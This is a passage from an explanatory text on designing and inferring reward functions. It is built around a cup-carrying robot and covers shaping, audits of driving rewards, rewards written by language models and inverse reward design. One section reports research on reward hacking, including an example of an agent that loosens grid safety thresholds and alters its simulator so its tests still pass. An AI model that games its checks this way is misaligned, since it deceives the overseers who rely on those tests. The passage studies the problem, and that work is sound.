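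For the drinks, the neighbours are the two unacceptable policies, and the largest margin is zero. For the cup task, if the long way is the only acceptable policy and the reward may depend only on steps and spills, the inequality is −4 > −2 − 0.1θ, which holds for any θ above the break-even point of 20.

Abel and colleagues ran the test on random tasks, mostly in environments with four states and three actions and with γ = 0.95. Each data point came from 200 randomly chosen sets of acceptable policies. In nearly all settings, no reward could express some of the sets. The share of sets that a reward could express fell as the acceptable policies became more numerous or more different from one another. These results are evidence that inexpressible tasks are not just contrived exceptions, but a builder can't use them to estimate how often to expect one, because people don't choose what they want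 at random.

In another experiment, they used the method to construct a reward for a robot on a four-by-three grid with a goal, a fire and a 0.35 chance of slipping sideways. The two acceptable policies were extremely cautious near the fire. A learning program with the constructed reward quickly found one of them. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, the program settled on slightly different behaviour, so the obvious reward may not match the preferences even when a suitable one exists.

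A reward that passes the test in one home may also fail in another. Abel and colleagues proved this with two environments that have the same states and actions, but where an action that keeps the robot in place in one environment moves it in the other. The task is to take the first action in state 1 and the second action in state 2. In the first environment this means staying in state 1 and leaving state 2, so a reward of +1 for state 1 and −1 for state 2 works. The second environment needs the opposite signs, so no reward that depends only on the state works in both.

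The example relies on defining the task by the robot's actions. A person who cared about where the robot ends up would want different actions in the two homes, and one reward would work for both. Starting from a ranking of histories, as Bowling and colleagues do, has the advantage that the ranking doesn't refer to any particular environment. A builder who starts from acceptable policies can combine the inequalities for several known homes in one linear program to check whether a shared reward exists.

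### Repairs and what they cost

The usual fix is to add **memory to the state**, like the "has spilled" bit in the two-trip task. For the drinks, a bit that records which drink is on the first table is enough, because the reward can then be 1 for serving the other drink and 0 for repeating it. For preferences that are harder to accommodate, Pitis describes a general construction that treats two histories as the same state if they end in the same place and the person would rank all future plans identically after either. This construction can produce uncountably many states even if the original task has finitely many.

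A builder can instead let the reward depend on the whole history. Then the first four axioms are enough, because the reward for a step can be the amount by which it changes the utility of the history so far. But the robot, or whoever provides the reward, has to remember the whole history, which is as demanding as using it as the state.

The person also has to compare plans that follow different histories. These comparisons are hard to infer if a builder only asks what the robot should do next after each history, so *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) starts from an overall ranking.

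The builder might instead set a constraint, asking for as little waiting as possible with at most a 0.05 chance of a spill. The short way breaks this limit, so the long way is better. But tossing a coin between the two routes has a spill chance of exactly 0.05, which meets the limit, and takes three steps on average, so it is better than always taking the long way. This violates independence, because mixing each route half and half with the long way reverses their order. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example, and another in which a constraint violates continuity.

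No value of θ can reproduce the constrained solution, because a mixture of the two routes is never better than the better route, and only equals it at the break-even point. A constraint can therefore express something that a single reward can't, though a person who asks for a 5% limit may not expect the robot to choose its route at random when their laptop is at risk.

The builder can give each objective, such as safety, speed or energy use, its own reward. Bowling and colleagues cite a 2022 proof by Miura that multiple rewards can express strictly more preferences than a single reward, but note that this approach gives up at least one of the axioms. Unless the builder adds a rule for trading off the objectives, the robot may have no best policy.

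One such rule is strict priority, in which a lower objective counts only when the higher ones are tied. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, recommend it for making a robot obey a command to shut down, since such a command leaves little room for uncertainty. They acknowledge that it works badly for vaguer commands. A robot that gave strict priority to "do not kill" might refuse to drive out for coffee, because any drive has some chance of killing someone. In the cup task, strict priority for avoiding spills would make the robot accept a detour of any length to remove even a small chance of a spill.

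### When the person cannot compare the options

All these repairs assume that the person knows what they prefer. Completeness is the hardest axiom to defend here. Suppose a robot could watch an elderly woman's bedroom through a camera at night. It would notice if she fell but would intrude on her privacy, and she may be unable to say which matters more. She isn't indifferent, because a slightly sharper camera wouldn't settle the question for her.

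Benavoli and colleagues represent such a person with several utility functions, and count one option as better only if it is better on all of them. Say the camera scores 10 for safety and 2 for privacy, while no camera scores 4 and 9. Neither option is better on both. If she has to give the robot an answer, she must weigh safety against privacy, and Benavoli and colleagues assume that the weight varies a little each time. The camera scores higher overall when safety has more than about 54% of the weight. If her weight varies around that figure, she will say yes on some days and no on others.

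If a person's choices reflect two utilities, a robot that assumes a single utility function will provably mistake this for unreliability. Her choices will seem noisiest where the two utilities conflict, but she would quite consistently reject a camera that detects falls as well as another but also sends the video to its manufacturer. The mistake matters because, in one version of the assistance game, a robot that is certain of its estimate and believes the person makes mistakes never lets her decide.

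Their remedy is to accept "I can't compare these" as an answer. If she is otherwise rational, the robot then never has an option that is clearly better than leaving the decision to her. The drawback is that the robot has to learn several utility functions, which takes more evidence than learning one, and it can act on its own judgment only when one option is at least as good as the others under all of them.

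A related objection is that people often choose irrationally. Bowling and colleagues answer it by distinguishing a person's goals from how well the person pursues them. That distinction doesn't help with the camera, because the woman has no settled ranking to pursue.

### Whether an approximate reward is enough

A builder could reasonably reply that the reward only needs to capture enough of a person's preferences for the robot to do its job. The cup robot behaves identically for every θ above 20, so the person never has to decide whether a wet laptop is as bad as 30 steps of waiting or 50. Pitis proved that if preferences satisfy the seven axioms and an optimal policy exists, then for any fixed γ below 1, some reward function makes that policy optimal. Abel and Ho add that Markov rewards suit the standard methods of planning and learning, which is a good reason to accept some inaccuracy.

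Abel and colleagues also tested a looser requirement, under which acceptable policies may differ in value as long as each has a higher value than every unacceptable one. Many more of their random tasks had a suitable reward under this rule. Suppose the person with the two tables wants tea on at least one of them. No reward can make the three acceptable policies equal and still better than two coffees. But a reward of 1 per tea gives them totals of 2, 1 and 1, against 0 for two coffees. The robot will always serve two teas, which is acceptable. The looser rule doesn't help someone who wants exactly one of each, because the totals for the two acceptable policies still add up to the same number as the totals for the two unacceptable ones.

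The reply is weaker for a robot that doesn't find the best policy. Pitis warns that a reward with the right optimum can still rank the other policies wrongly. On the cliff, such a reward would lead a walker who never discovers the low path to choose the middle path, worth 0, over the high path, worth 50. A robot that learns by trial and error may stop at a second-best policy, so the builder should check how the reward ranks the policies the robot is likely to reach, as well as which policy it ranks best.

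An approximate reward doesn't solve the problem of the camera either. Any single reward ranks one option above the other or ties them, and the robot will act on that as if it were the woman's own view. The builder can let her, rather than the robot, decide each night whether the camera is on. The reward then only has to cover choices between options she can compare, such as whether the robot should carry a cup over her laptop to save two steps.

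## Writing the reward function by hand and testing it

If a reward function can express the person's preferences, the most direct way to get one is to write it by hand. The builder can then check it with pencil and paper before any robot learns from it. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) devised eight such checks. They applied them to reward functions that researchers had written for self-driving cars, and most of the functions failed.

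### From a list of outcomes to a set of weights

The builder first lists the outcomes that matter to the people the robot affects. Knox and colleagues' list for driving has eight entries, including progress, collisions, fuel, the passengers' experience and effects on the world outside the car. Any outcome missing from the list has a weight of zero, so a planner will allow any amount of it to save one step of waiting.

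Each entry should measure an outcome rather than a method of achieving it. "The laptop got wet" is an outcome, whereas "the robot came within 30 centimetres of the laptop" is an event that tends to lead to one. If somebody puts a lid on the cup, a robot penalised for wet laptops can take the shorter route, but one penalised for closeness will still make an unnecessary detour.

Outcomes can be hard to measure too. Suppose a taxi's reward depends on the share of the route it covers. Knox and colleagues point out that a taxi that always stops halfway would score the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off, even though they would rather use the one that cancels.

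The entries then need a common unit. The cup task uses steps of waiting, but money also works. Knox and colleagues were surprised by how many driving outcomes already have a price. For example, the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, which officials use to weigh small reductions in the risk of death against their cost. If the cup robot's owner would pay 10 cents to save a step of waiting and $5 to avoid a spill, θ is 50.

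A builder can also set the weights by asking the person about trade-offs, such as "How many extra steps would you wait to avoid a one-in-ten chance of a spill?" This has a clear meaning, unlike "How bad is a wet laptop, from 1 to 100?" An answer of five steps gives θ = 50, and half a step gives θ = 5. Asking again with a different probability is a useful check. Someone who would wait five steps to avoid a 0.1 chance should wait one step to avoid a 0.02 chance. If they say three, they may have misunderstood the question, or their preferences may violate the independence axiom.

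### Hints that leave the best policy unchanged

A reward that measures only outcomes can be hard to learn from, because a robot that explores at random may take a very long time to reach the table. Builders therefore add smaller rewards along the way, which is called **reward shaping**. These added rewards can easily change which policy is best. Suppose the builder gives a bonus of 4 for reaching the position over the laptop, since that is halfway to the table. For the person with θ = 50, the short way is now worth −2 − 5 + 4 = −3, which is better than the long way's −4, so the robot carries the cup over the laptop.

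Bonuses can also lead a program to repeat a behaviour just to keep collecting them. In the late 1990s, Randløv and Alstrøm trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal, in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*. When they rewarded progress towards the goal, the program learned to ride in circles, because it collected the bonus on each approach and was not penalised for riding away.

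The remedy is to charge for moving away. The builder gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its **potential**, which is higher for states closer to success. The bonus for moving from s to s′ is then

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

In the cup task, let the potential be minus the number of steps to the table, taking the shorter route from the counter.

| Route | Potentials along the way | Bonuses | Total bonus |
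|---|---|---|---|
| Short | −2, −1, 0 | +1, +1 | +2 |
| Long | −2, −3, −2, −1, 0 | −1, +1, +1, +1 | +2 |

Both routes gain 2, so the break-even value of θ is still 20. The same happens with any potential, because each intermediate state's potential enters the sum once with a plus and once with a minus. Over a run of T steps,

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

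If the potential is zero wherever a run can end, only −Φ(s₀) remains, and the robot doesn't choose the starting state s₀. The condition about endings is easy to overlook. If a run could also end on the floor beside the table, in a state with a potential of 5, the potential would reward the robot for ending there.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known failures of shaping to bonuses that did not come from a potential. They also proved that, unless the builder knows more about the MDP, the only changes guaranteed not to make a bad policy optimal are adding a bonus that comes from a potential and rescaling the whole reward.

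In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) extended the guarantee from the best policy to the ranking of all policies. They proved that in tasks without an end, potential-based shaping preserves this ranking if the policies start from the same distribution of states. This helps when a robot stops learning at a second-best policy, because shaping won't have changed how that policy compares with the others.

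Potential-based shaping in effect gives the robot a first guess about which states are promising, and experience can correct a bad guess. Many learning programs keep an estimate of the return from each action in each state. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that using the potentials to set the initial estimates leads to exactly the same updates as adding the bonuses.

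### Eight checks and an audit of driving research

Knox and colleagues' checks cover shaping and several other common mistakes. A reward that fails any of the first four checks in the table has a flaw, while failing any of the last four is a warning that it may have one.

| Check | What the builder looks for | Example from the cup task |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | A reward for a method, with no guarantee that the best policy stays the same | A bonus for reaching the laptop |
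| Order of preference | Two runs that people and the reward rank differently | A spill ranks above the long way |
| Indifference point | The level of risk at which a gamble and a safe option have equal value | With θ = 10, the robot accepts a spill chance of up to 0.2 |
| Learnable loophole | Bad behaviour in a trained robot that increases its reward | Pacing back and forth for progress bonuses |
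| Missing outcome | Something people care about that the reward omits | Noise at night |
| Redundant outcome | Two entries that measure the same harm | Separate penalties for a spill and for a wet laptop |
| Trial-and-error design | Weights that the builder adjusted until the robot behaved well | A lower θ because the robot was slow to learn the long way |
| Incomplete description | No statement of the reward, discount factor, step length or rule for ending a run | A list of penalties without γ |

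Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, published between 2017 and 2020, and examined 10 of them closely. At least 13 of the 19 used shaping, which adds hints about how to behave to the true reward. These hints encouraged cars to stay in the centre of the lane, to overtake or to avoid changing lanes, which are usually good habits but are wrong when a pedestrian steps into the road. Eight of these 13 papers were among the 10 examined closely, and none of the eight separated the hints from the true reward or discussed whether the hints were safe.

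For nine of the papers, the reviewers could estimate the return of a car that crashes halfway to its destination and of a car that stays parked. Under seven of the nine reward functions, the crash had the higher return. One of these awarded up to 5 points for every tenth of a second at the right speed and deducted 10 for a collision, so about two tenths of a second of good driving offset a crash.

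All eight teams that told the reviewers how they designed their rewards had used trial and error. They trained a car, watched it drive, adjusted the weights and started again. This can hide a bad reward, because the designer is fitting the weights to one learning algorithm and one length of training. A better algorithm or a longer run may find behaviour that the designer never saw. Knox and colleagues accept trial and error for hints that the designer keeps separate from the true reward, and for cases where watching the robot teaches the designer something new about what people want.

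### How much risk a reward allows

The indifference-point check turns the continuity axiom into a measurement. Suppose a car's return is 10 for completing a 10 km trip, 0 for staying parked and −90 for crashing halfway. Driving and staying parked are equally good if the probability p of completing the trip satisfies

$$10p - 90(1-p) = 0$$

This gives p = 0.9, or nine completed trips for every crash. Including the half trip that ends in the crash, the car covers 9.5 × 10 = 95 km per collision. Under this reward, sending out a car that crashes every 100 km is better than leaving it parked.

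If the car earns 1 point per kilometre, its return of −90 consists of 5 points for the first half of the trip and a crash penalty of 95. The penalty equals the number of kilometres per collision because a car that drives D kilometres between collisions earns D points and incurs one penalty, so it breaks even when the penalty is D. A builder who takes one collision per 500,000 km as the human-level rate therefore needs a penalty of 500,000, more than 5,000 times the original.

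None of the nine driving rewards required a car to be safer than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. Even the most cautious one favoured driving over staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues estimated for such a teenager. (One of the nine was for a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.)

One practical argument for small penalties is that a car that is still learning crashes constantly, and with a penalty of 500,000 it may learn to stay parked and never improve. Knox and colleagues reply that the true reward describes the task and shouldn't depend on how well the car currently drives. They suggest starting with a car that can already drive reasonably well, or raising the penalty gradually during training until it reaches its true value. Either way, the finished policy has to satisfy the reward the builder meant.

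### Measuring agreement with a person's rankings

The preference check compares two runs at a time. To score a whole reward function, Muslimani and colleagues proposed the **Trajectory Alignment Coefficient**, which compares a person's ranking of several runs, or of gambles between runs, with the ranking that the reward implies. If P pairs are in the same order in both rankings and Q pairs are in opposite orders, then without ties the score is

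$$\frac{P-Q}{P+Q}$$

It ranges from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement, and the full formula adjusts for ties. The builder doesn't need to know the true reward.

Suppose the person's θ is 50 but the builder has written 10.

| Option | Value with θ = 50 | Value with θ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Short way, certainly no spill | −2 | −2 |
| Long way | −4 | −4 |
| Short way, 0.1 chance of a spill | −7 | −3 |
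| Short way, certain spill | −52 | −12 |

Five of the six pairs are in the same order and one is reversed, so the score is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. The reward function in a driving example from Muslimani and colleagues has the same score, because its only error is ranking a 10% chance of a crash above staying parked.

Despite the score of 0.67, the cup robot will make the wrong choice every time, because the choice it faces is the one pair in the wrong order. Without the gamble, the three certain outcomes alone would have given a perfect score of 1. The person should therefore rank the options the robot is likely to choose between, including risky ones, and the builder should check which pairs disagree as well as the total score.

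Two small studies suggest that the score helps people who design rewards. In the 2025 study, 11 practitioners repeatedly chose between two reward functions for a simulated animal that has to find food and water. They picked the one that led to better behaviour 65% of the time when they saw only the functions, and 93% of the time when they also saw the scores. The rankings came from the task's own performance measure, so the study didn't test whether a person could supply an equally reliable ranking.

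In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave another 11 practitioners a harder task. They had to use an expert's preferences between pairs of video clips to choose eight weights for landing a simulated spacecraft. Everyone could see the return that their weights gave to each clip, and six of the 11 also saw the score. Programs trained on the rewards from those six landed on the target 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five. With groups this small, the size of the difference is very uncertain. People who saw the score still adjusted their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 times for those who didn't.

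### Reward functions written by language models

Language models can do much of this adjusting. Usually, a model reads a description of the task and often the simulator's source code, writes several reward functions as programs, and revises them based on how well the trained robots perform. *Weights or Skills?* (2026), a survey of robot learning, reports that rewards written by an early system called Eureka outperformed those written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks.

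*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which a program has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. A language model wrote a reward that included 0.02 for every step forward, and the program learned to walk in circles, reaching the goal only about 5% of the time. The rewards in this study were hints added to a reward for finishing, but they didn't have to be derived from a potential function, so they could change which policy was best.

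| Reward | Success on the key-and-door task | Success on a lava-avoidance task |
|---|---|---|
| No hints | 2% | 64% |
| Hints from one request to the model | 58% | 38% |
| Hints after up to three revisions | 98% | 54% |
| Hints by a person | 100% | 63% |

Revision helped greatly with the key and door, but on the task with lava the program did best without hints. Much of the benefit seems to come from a list of common mistakes in the model's instructions for revising. On another task with a key, revising with only the numerical results led to 12% success, and adding the list raised this to 71%. When Wang and colleagues also put the same advice in the first request, they could no longer establish a benefit from revision in any of six comparisons. A builder should therefore include such a list from the start.

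The results of larger searches still need checking. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compared six published methods under matched conditions and tested 30 refinements, only four of which clearly helped. Nine simulated humanoids scored above 75% on the benchmark's hand-written rewards for walking and crawling, but two of the researchers watched them and judged that all nine moved unnaturally. The researchers then wrote simple scripts that made the humanoid hop while facing backward or rock in place, and these scored about as well, which showed that the fault was in the hand-written rewards.

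In the same study, a simulated care robot scored well on the main reward for scratching a patient's itch, even though at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. A separate measure of the patient's preferences gave this behaviour a low score. People watching a video may also miss such a problem because force is hard to see, and models that judge robots from video have the same limitation.

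The language model in these systems designs rewards by trial and error, so the objections of Knox and colleagues apply to it as much as to a person. A safer arrangement is to have people write and check the true reward, let the model write only the hints, and judge every trained robot by the true reward. The true reward may still omit outcomes that nobody thought to include.

### Proxy rewards and very capable agents

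A more capable agent can find more ways to exploit an omission in the reward function. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) revisits a set of small test worlds for AI safety and concludes that such failures are a structural result of optimising proxies with capable models. The models it studied were competent enough to find a rewarding strategy early and settled on it before discovering the safe one.

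Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider how bad the results could be. In one example, an agent maintains the software for an electricity grid and is rewarded when the grid has few outages and the software passes simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them. It then alters the simulator so that the software still passes the tests. Only a competent agent could do either of these things. The designer can forbid these two tricks after learning of them, but can't list every other trick in advance.

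Marklund and colleagues' mathematical model gives each outcome a true reward between −1 and 1. The designer fixes a proxy reward before the agent learns about its environment. The agent then learns everything about the environment and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. Marklund and colleagues compare the result with two baselines. The first is the value of the best policy that uses no information, which is like a robot with untrained controls falling over and lying there. The second, V̄, is the value of skilfully maximising a reward unrelated to what the designer wants. They expect V̄ to be close to zero and much worse than the first baseline. They call a result catastrophic if its expected true reward is below a threshold V† that lies between the two baselines.

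Their main theorem says how much information about the true reward r\* the proxy r̂ must contain to avoid catastrophe:

$$I(r^*;\hat r)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{p}\,D\big(V^\dagger\,\big\|\,\bar V+\bar\sigma/2\big)$$

Here p is the highest average chance, across all outcomes, that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome, where the average is over possible environments. σ̄ is the spread of the true reward around V̄, and D measures in bits how far apart two probabilities are. If V† is 0.5 and V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If p is also one in a million, the proxy has to contain at least 4 million bits.

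That is only half a megabyte, which a designer could easily supply. Marklund and colleagues expect the requirement to be vastly larger in practice. An outcome in their grid example is the agent's entire observation history, so they suggest that specifying one safe outcome might take terabytes. The proxy would also have to cover millions or billions of alternatives, because any particular outcome is unlikely to be attainable. Whether the requirement is too large to meet depends on how rare safe outcomes are and how unlikely each one is to be attainable, and the theorem doesn't establish either.

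The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is bad gives no information about any other. A second version allows groups of outcomes with identical rewards, but the groups are still independent of one another. The cup task is at the opposite extreme, because one answer about θ fixes the value of every possible run. Real preferences are somewhere in between. A person who dislikes wet laptops probably dislikes wet phones, but a reward function that covers only spills gives no information about how bad it is for the robot to block the fire exit. The theorem is most relevant to outcomes like the blocked exit, which have little in common with anything the designer considered.

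Marklund and colleagues proved that, under a mild condition, even a proxy with very little information can lead to better results than an uninformed policy if the agent doesn't optimise it too hard. The proof shows that a suitable proxy and limit exist, but not how to find them. In practice, developers limit optimisation by keeping a new policy close to an existing one or stopping training early, which gives up some of the possible benefit.

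All of these results apply to a reward that the designer fixes in advance. Marklund and colleagues suggest that an agent could instead keep updating its proxy by asking the designer questions and responding to feedback. The cup robot's builder can allow for this by treating the written θ as evidence about what the person wants. The robot can then revise its estimate of those preferences when the person moves the laptop out of its way.

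## Inferring the unknown reward from what the person does

When a person moves a laptop out of the robot's way, the robot can learn something about θ, but only if the builder has specified how people with different values of θ would behave. The model needs a **prior**, which gives each value of θ a probability before any evidence, and a **likelihood**, which gives the probability of the observed behaviour for each value of θ. Bayes' rule multiplies the two to get the posterior:

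$$P(\theta\mid\text{behaviour})\;\propto\;P(\text{behaviour}\mid\theta)\,P(\theta)$$

**Inverse reinforcement learning** infers a reward function from behaviour, the reverse of reinforcement learning, which looks for good behaviour given a reward. Early methods looked for a single reward function that explained what an expert did, though there are usually many. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir proposed computing a probability for each of them instead. In their example, an expert keeps choosing an action that can lead to any of three states, and a high reward in any one of them would explain the choice.

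### Features and priors

Most of this work assumes that the return of a run ξ is a weighted sum of its features:

$$R(\xi)=\theta\cdot\phi(\xi)=\sum_i \theta_i\,\phi_i(\xi)$$

In the cup task, the features φ are the number of steps and the number of spills. Their weights are −1 and −50 for the person who values the laptop, and −1 and −5 for the person who doesn't. A robot that also has to keep the cup upright and stay away from people would need two more weights. The linear form saves computation because the value of a policy is the weights times its expected features, which the robot can compute once and reuse for every θ.

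The prior encodes what the builder already knows about the reward. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior for a builder who knows nothing. If most states probably don't matter, they suggest a prior concentrated near zero. If the task has a goal, they suggest one that favours very high and very low rewards. They also tested a prior for adventure games in which similar situations tend to have similar rewards. With this prior, they recovered the rewards significantly better than with priors that lacked this assumption.

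A prior can also rule values out. If the builder allows only θ = 5 and θ = 50, no amount of evidence will lead the robot to 15.

### One update, worked through

For the likelihood, the builder needs a model of how people choose. The usual one is the **Boltzmann choice model**, in which a person picks option c from a set C with probability

$$P(c\mid\theta)=\frac{\exp(\beta\,V_\theta(c))}{\sum_{c'\in C}\exp(\beta\,V_\theta(c'))}$$

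V_θ(c) is the value of option c to a person with reward parameter θ, and β measures how reliably they choose well. At β = 0 they choose at random, and when β is large they almost always pick the best option.

Suppose the robot considers θ = 50 and θ = 5 equally likely, and then sees the person carry a cup the long way.

| | θ = 50 | θ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the long way | −4 | −4 |
| Value of the short way | −7 | −2.5 |
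| Probability of the long way, β = 1 | 0.953 | 0.182 |
| Probability of the long way, β = 0.1 | 0.574 | 0.463 |

With β = 1, the posterior probability of θ = 50 is 0.953/(0.953 + 0.182), or 0.84. With β = 0.1 it is only 0.55, because a person this unreliable often takes the long way even if they don't care about the laptop. At β = 0.1, the robot would have to see the person take the long way eight times to become as confident as it is after seeing it once at β = 1.

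The posterior also depends on the prior. If the robot had started with a probability of 0.1 for θ = 50, seeing one long trip at β = 1 would have raised that probability to 0.37.

A second long trip raises the probability from 0.84 to 0.96, provided the two choices are independent given θ. Ramachandran and Amir make this assumption for every step the expert takes. The assumption is doubtful for a person who habitually takes the long way, because ten habitual trips may provide little more evidence than one.

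β has two common interpretations. Computer scientists usually treat a low β as a sign that the person makes mistakes. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive the formula by assuming that people settle for an option that is good enough on average, and otherwise assuming as little as possible. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that economists get the same probabilities from a person who never errs but knows things the observer doesn't, such as that a chair is blocking the short route. On the economists' interpretation, a robot that corrects the person's apparent mistakes ignores what the person knew.

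The method also works on a very large scale. Rawat and Rust describe a 360-million-parameter model of route preferences that Google Maps inferred from 110 million trips. The model improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%, and they believe it is the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning.

### The same formula for other kinds of evidence

Jeon and colleagues point out that many kinds of human behaviour can be read as a choice between ways the robot might act. The builder has to decide which options the person was choosing from and what each one means for the robot's behaviour.

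| Evidence | What the person chose | What they could have chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | The route they took | Any other route |
| Comparison | The run they preferred | The other run they saw |
| Physical correction | The robot's path after a push | The paths after other pushes |
| Switching the robot off | What it had done so far, then standing still | Letting it finish |
| Written reward | The behaviour it causes in the designer's tests | The behaviour that other rewards would cause |

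The last column is often a guess. If a chair was blocking the short way, the person had only one route, so their long trip is no evidence about θ.

**Demonstrations** need care when the outcome depends on luck. Ramachandran and Amir's likelihood uses the expected value of each action, as the update above does, but some methods apply the formula to the return of each complete run. In the cup task, that would treat the person as choosing between the long way (−4), a short trip without a spill (−2) and a short trip with one (−2 − θ), even though nobody can choose not to spill. With β = 1, the long way would then have a probability of about 0.12 whether θ is 50 or 5, so the robot would learn almost nothing about θ from seeing the person take it.

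For **comparisons** between two runs A and B, the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(A\succ B\mid\theta)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(-\beta\,[R_\theta(A)-R_\theta(B)]\big)}$$

A comparison is easier to give than a demonstration, especially with a hard-to-steer robot arm, but it provides at most one bit of information. In *Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback*, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2021) also let people answer "about equal", which they model as meaning that the two returns are too close to tell apart.

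**Physical corrections** are the subject of Losey and O'Malley (2018), in *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections*, whose example is also a robot that may carry coffee over a laptop. The standard method compares the features of the corrected path ξ_h with those of the robot's own path ξ:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{new}}=\hat\theta+\alpha\,[\phi(\xi_h)-\phi(\xi)]$$

Here α is a learning rate. A feature's weight rises if the push gives the path more of that feature and falls if it gives the path less. The push only has to improve the path, so the person doesn't need to show the robot the best one.

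This rule gives a single estimate without measuring its uncertainty. Suppose the person pushes the arm away from the laptop and, in doing so, also moves it away from a nearby table. The robot will then avoid both, though the person may be happy for it to cross the table. Losey and O'Malley replace α with a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking an uncertain quantity, which also records how uncertain each weight is. The weight for the laptop can then have low uncertainty while the weight for the table has high uncertainty. The robot can practise in a setting where the next push will show whether the person also wants it to avoid the table, or keep clear of the table if no more corrections are coming.

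### A written reward as evidence

A designer who writes a reward function is also choosing from a set of options. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a designer is more likely to write a given proxy reward the better the behaviour it produces *in the environment the designer had in mind*, as judged by the true reward. If θ̃ is the proxy and M̃ is that environment, then

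$$P(\tilde\theta\mid\theta,\tilde M)\;\propto\;\exp\!\Big(\beta\;\mathbb{E}\big[\theta\cdot\phi(\xi)\;\big|\;\xi\sim\pi(\cdot\mid\tilde\theta,\tilde M)\big]\Big)$$

The expectation is the true return of a robot that follows the proxy in the test environment, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards.

Suppose the cup robot's designer can write either 5 or 50 for the spill penalty, and writes 5. If the test desk is empty, both numbers lead to the same behaviour, as before, so the 5 is no evidence about the true penalty θ, and the robot's probability that θ = 50 stays at 0.5. If there is a laptop on the desk, writing 5 sends the robot over it. With β = 1, the designer then writes 5 with probability 0.047 if θ is 50 and 0.818 if θ is 5, so the robot's probability that θ = 50 falls to about 0.05.

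The calculation takes a lot of computation in larger tasks because, to turn the formula into a probability, the robot has to work out how it would behave under every reward the designer could have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use two shortcuts. One considers only a random sample of possible rewards. The other works out what the proxy would make the robot do in the test environment, then treats this behaviour as if the designer had demonstrated it β times.

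They tested both in Lavaland, a simulated grid where a robot has to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. The designer's map was 70% dirt and 30% grass. The robot then had to cross maps that were 5% lava, which the designer had never considered.

In the simplest version, the robot had a lava detector, but the weight on its output was meaningless because that weight had made no difference on the designer's map. In another version, the robot had two sensors that had always agreed until it encountered lava, which one sensor read as the target and the other as grass. In the hardest versions, the robot had no lava detector and received 50 numbers describing each square. The designer had built the reward from examples of only dirt, grass and target.

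The robot drew a sample of reward functions from its posterior and judged each square by whichever function rated it lowest. It entered lava less often than a robot that took the proxy literally, even when it had no lava detector. Both robots did worse when the designer had first trained a program to classify each square as dirt, grass or target. The program sometimes labelled lava as the target, and the robot then had to reason from that label instead of the original numbers.

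Some of this success comes from the cautious planner, which avoids anything unfamiliar. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that it would also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. The designers were simulated, and the model treats their errors as random, whereas real designers may keep making the same mistake.

### What behaviour cannot reveal

Watching for longer doesn't always narrow θ down. If a person always takes the best route, a thousand trips by the long way show only that θ is at least 20, so the robot can't tell whether it is 30 or 300. The difference doesn't matter for choosing between the two existing routes, but it does if the robot gains the slow crossing described earlier, which is better than the long way only when θ is below 100.

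A person who sometimes errs reveals more about the reward than one who never does, because they err less often when the error would lose more reward. In the cup task, though, the probability of taking the long way depends only on β(0.1θ − 2). The person will take it on 95.3% of trips if β = 1 and θ = 50, if β = 3 and θ = 30, or if β = 0.5 and θ = 80. These three cases can be distinguished in a second situation, where the long way takes five steps, because the person would then take it on 88%, 50% and 92% of trips respectively.

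In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues worked out which differences between reward functions cannot be detected even with unlimited data. The table applies their results to the cup task and adds the question of scale.

| Difference that behaviour can't reveal | Example | Same best route here? | Same best route if the task changes? |
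|---|---|---|---|
| Scale, if β is unknown | Every reward is ten times larger and β ten times smaller | Yes | Yes |
| Potential-based shaping | Progress bonuses that cancel out over a run | Yes | Yes |
| Reward moved between outcomes of one action | A penalty of 5 for crossing the laptop instead of 50 for a spill | Yes | Not always |
| States nobody can reach | A penalty on a locked balcony | Yes | Not always |

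Fixing one of the weights, such as the step penalty of 1 in the cup task, removes the first ambiguity. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of methods for inferring travel preferences, warns that adding the same number to every step's reward leaves the best policy unchanged only if all runs are equally long. In the cup task, adding 1 per step would cancel the step penalty, and the robot would always take the long way.

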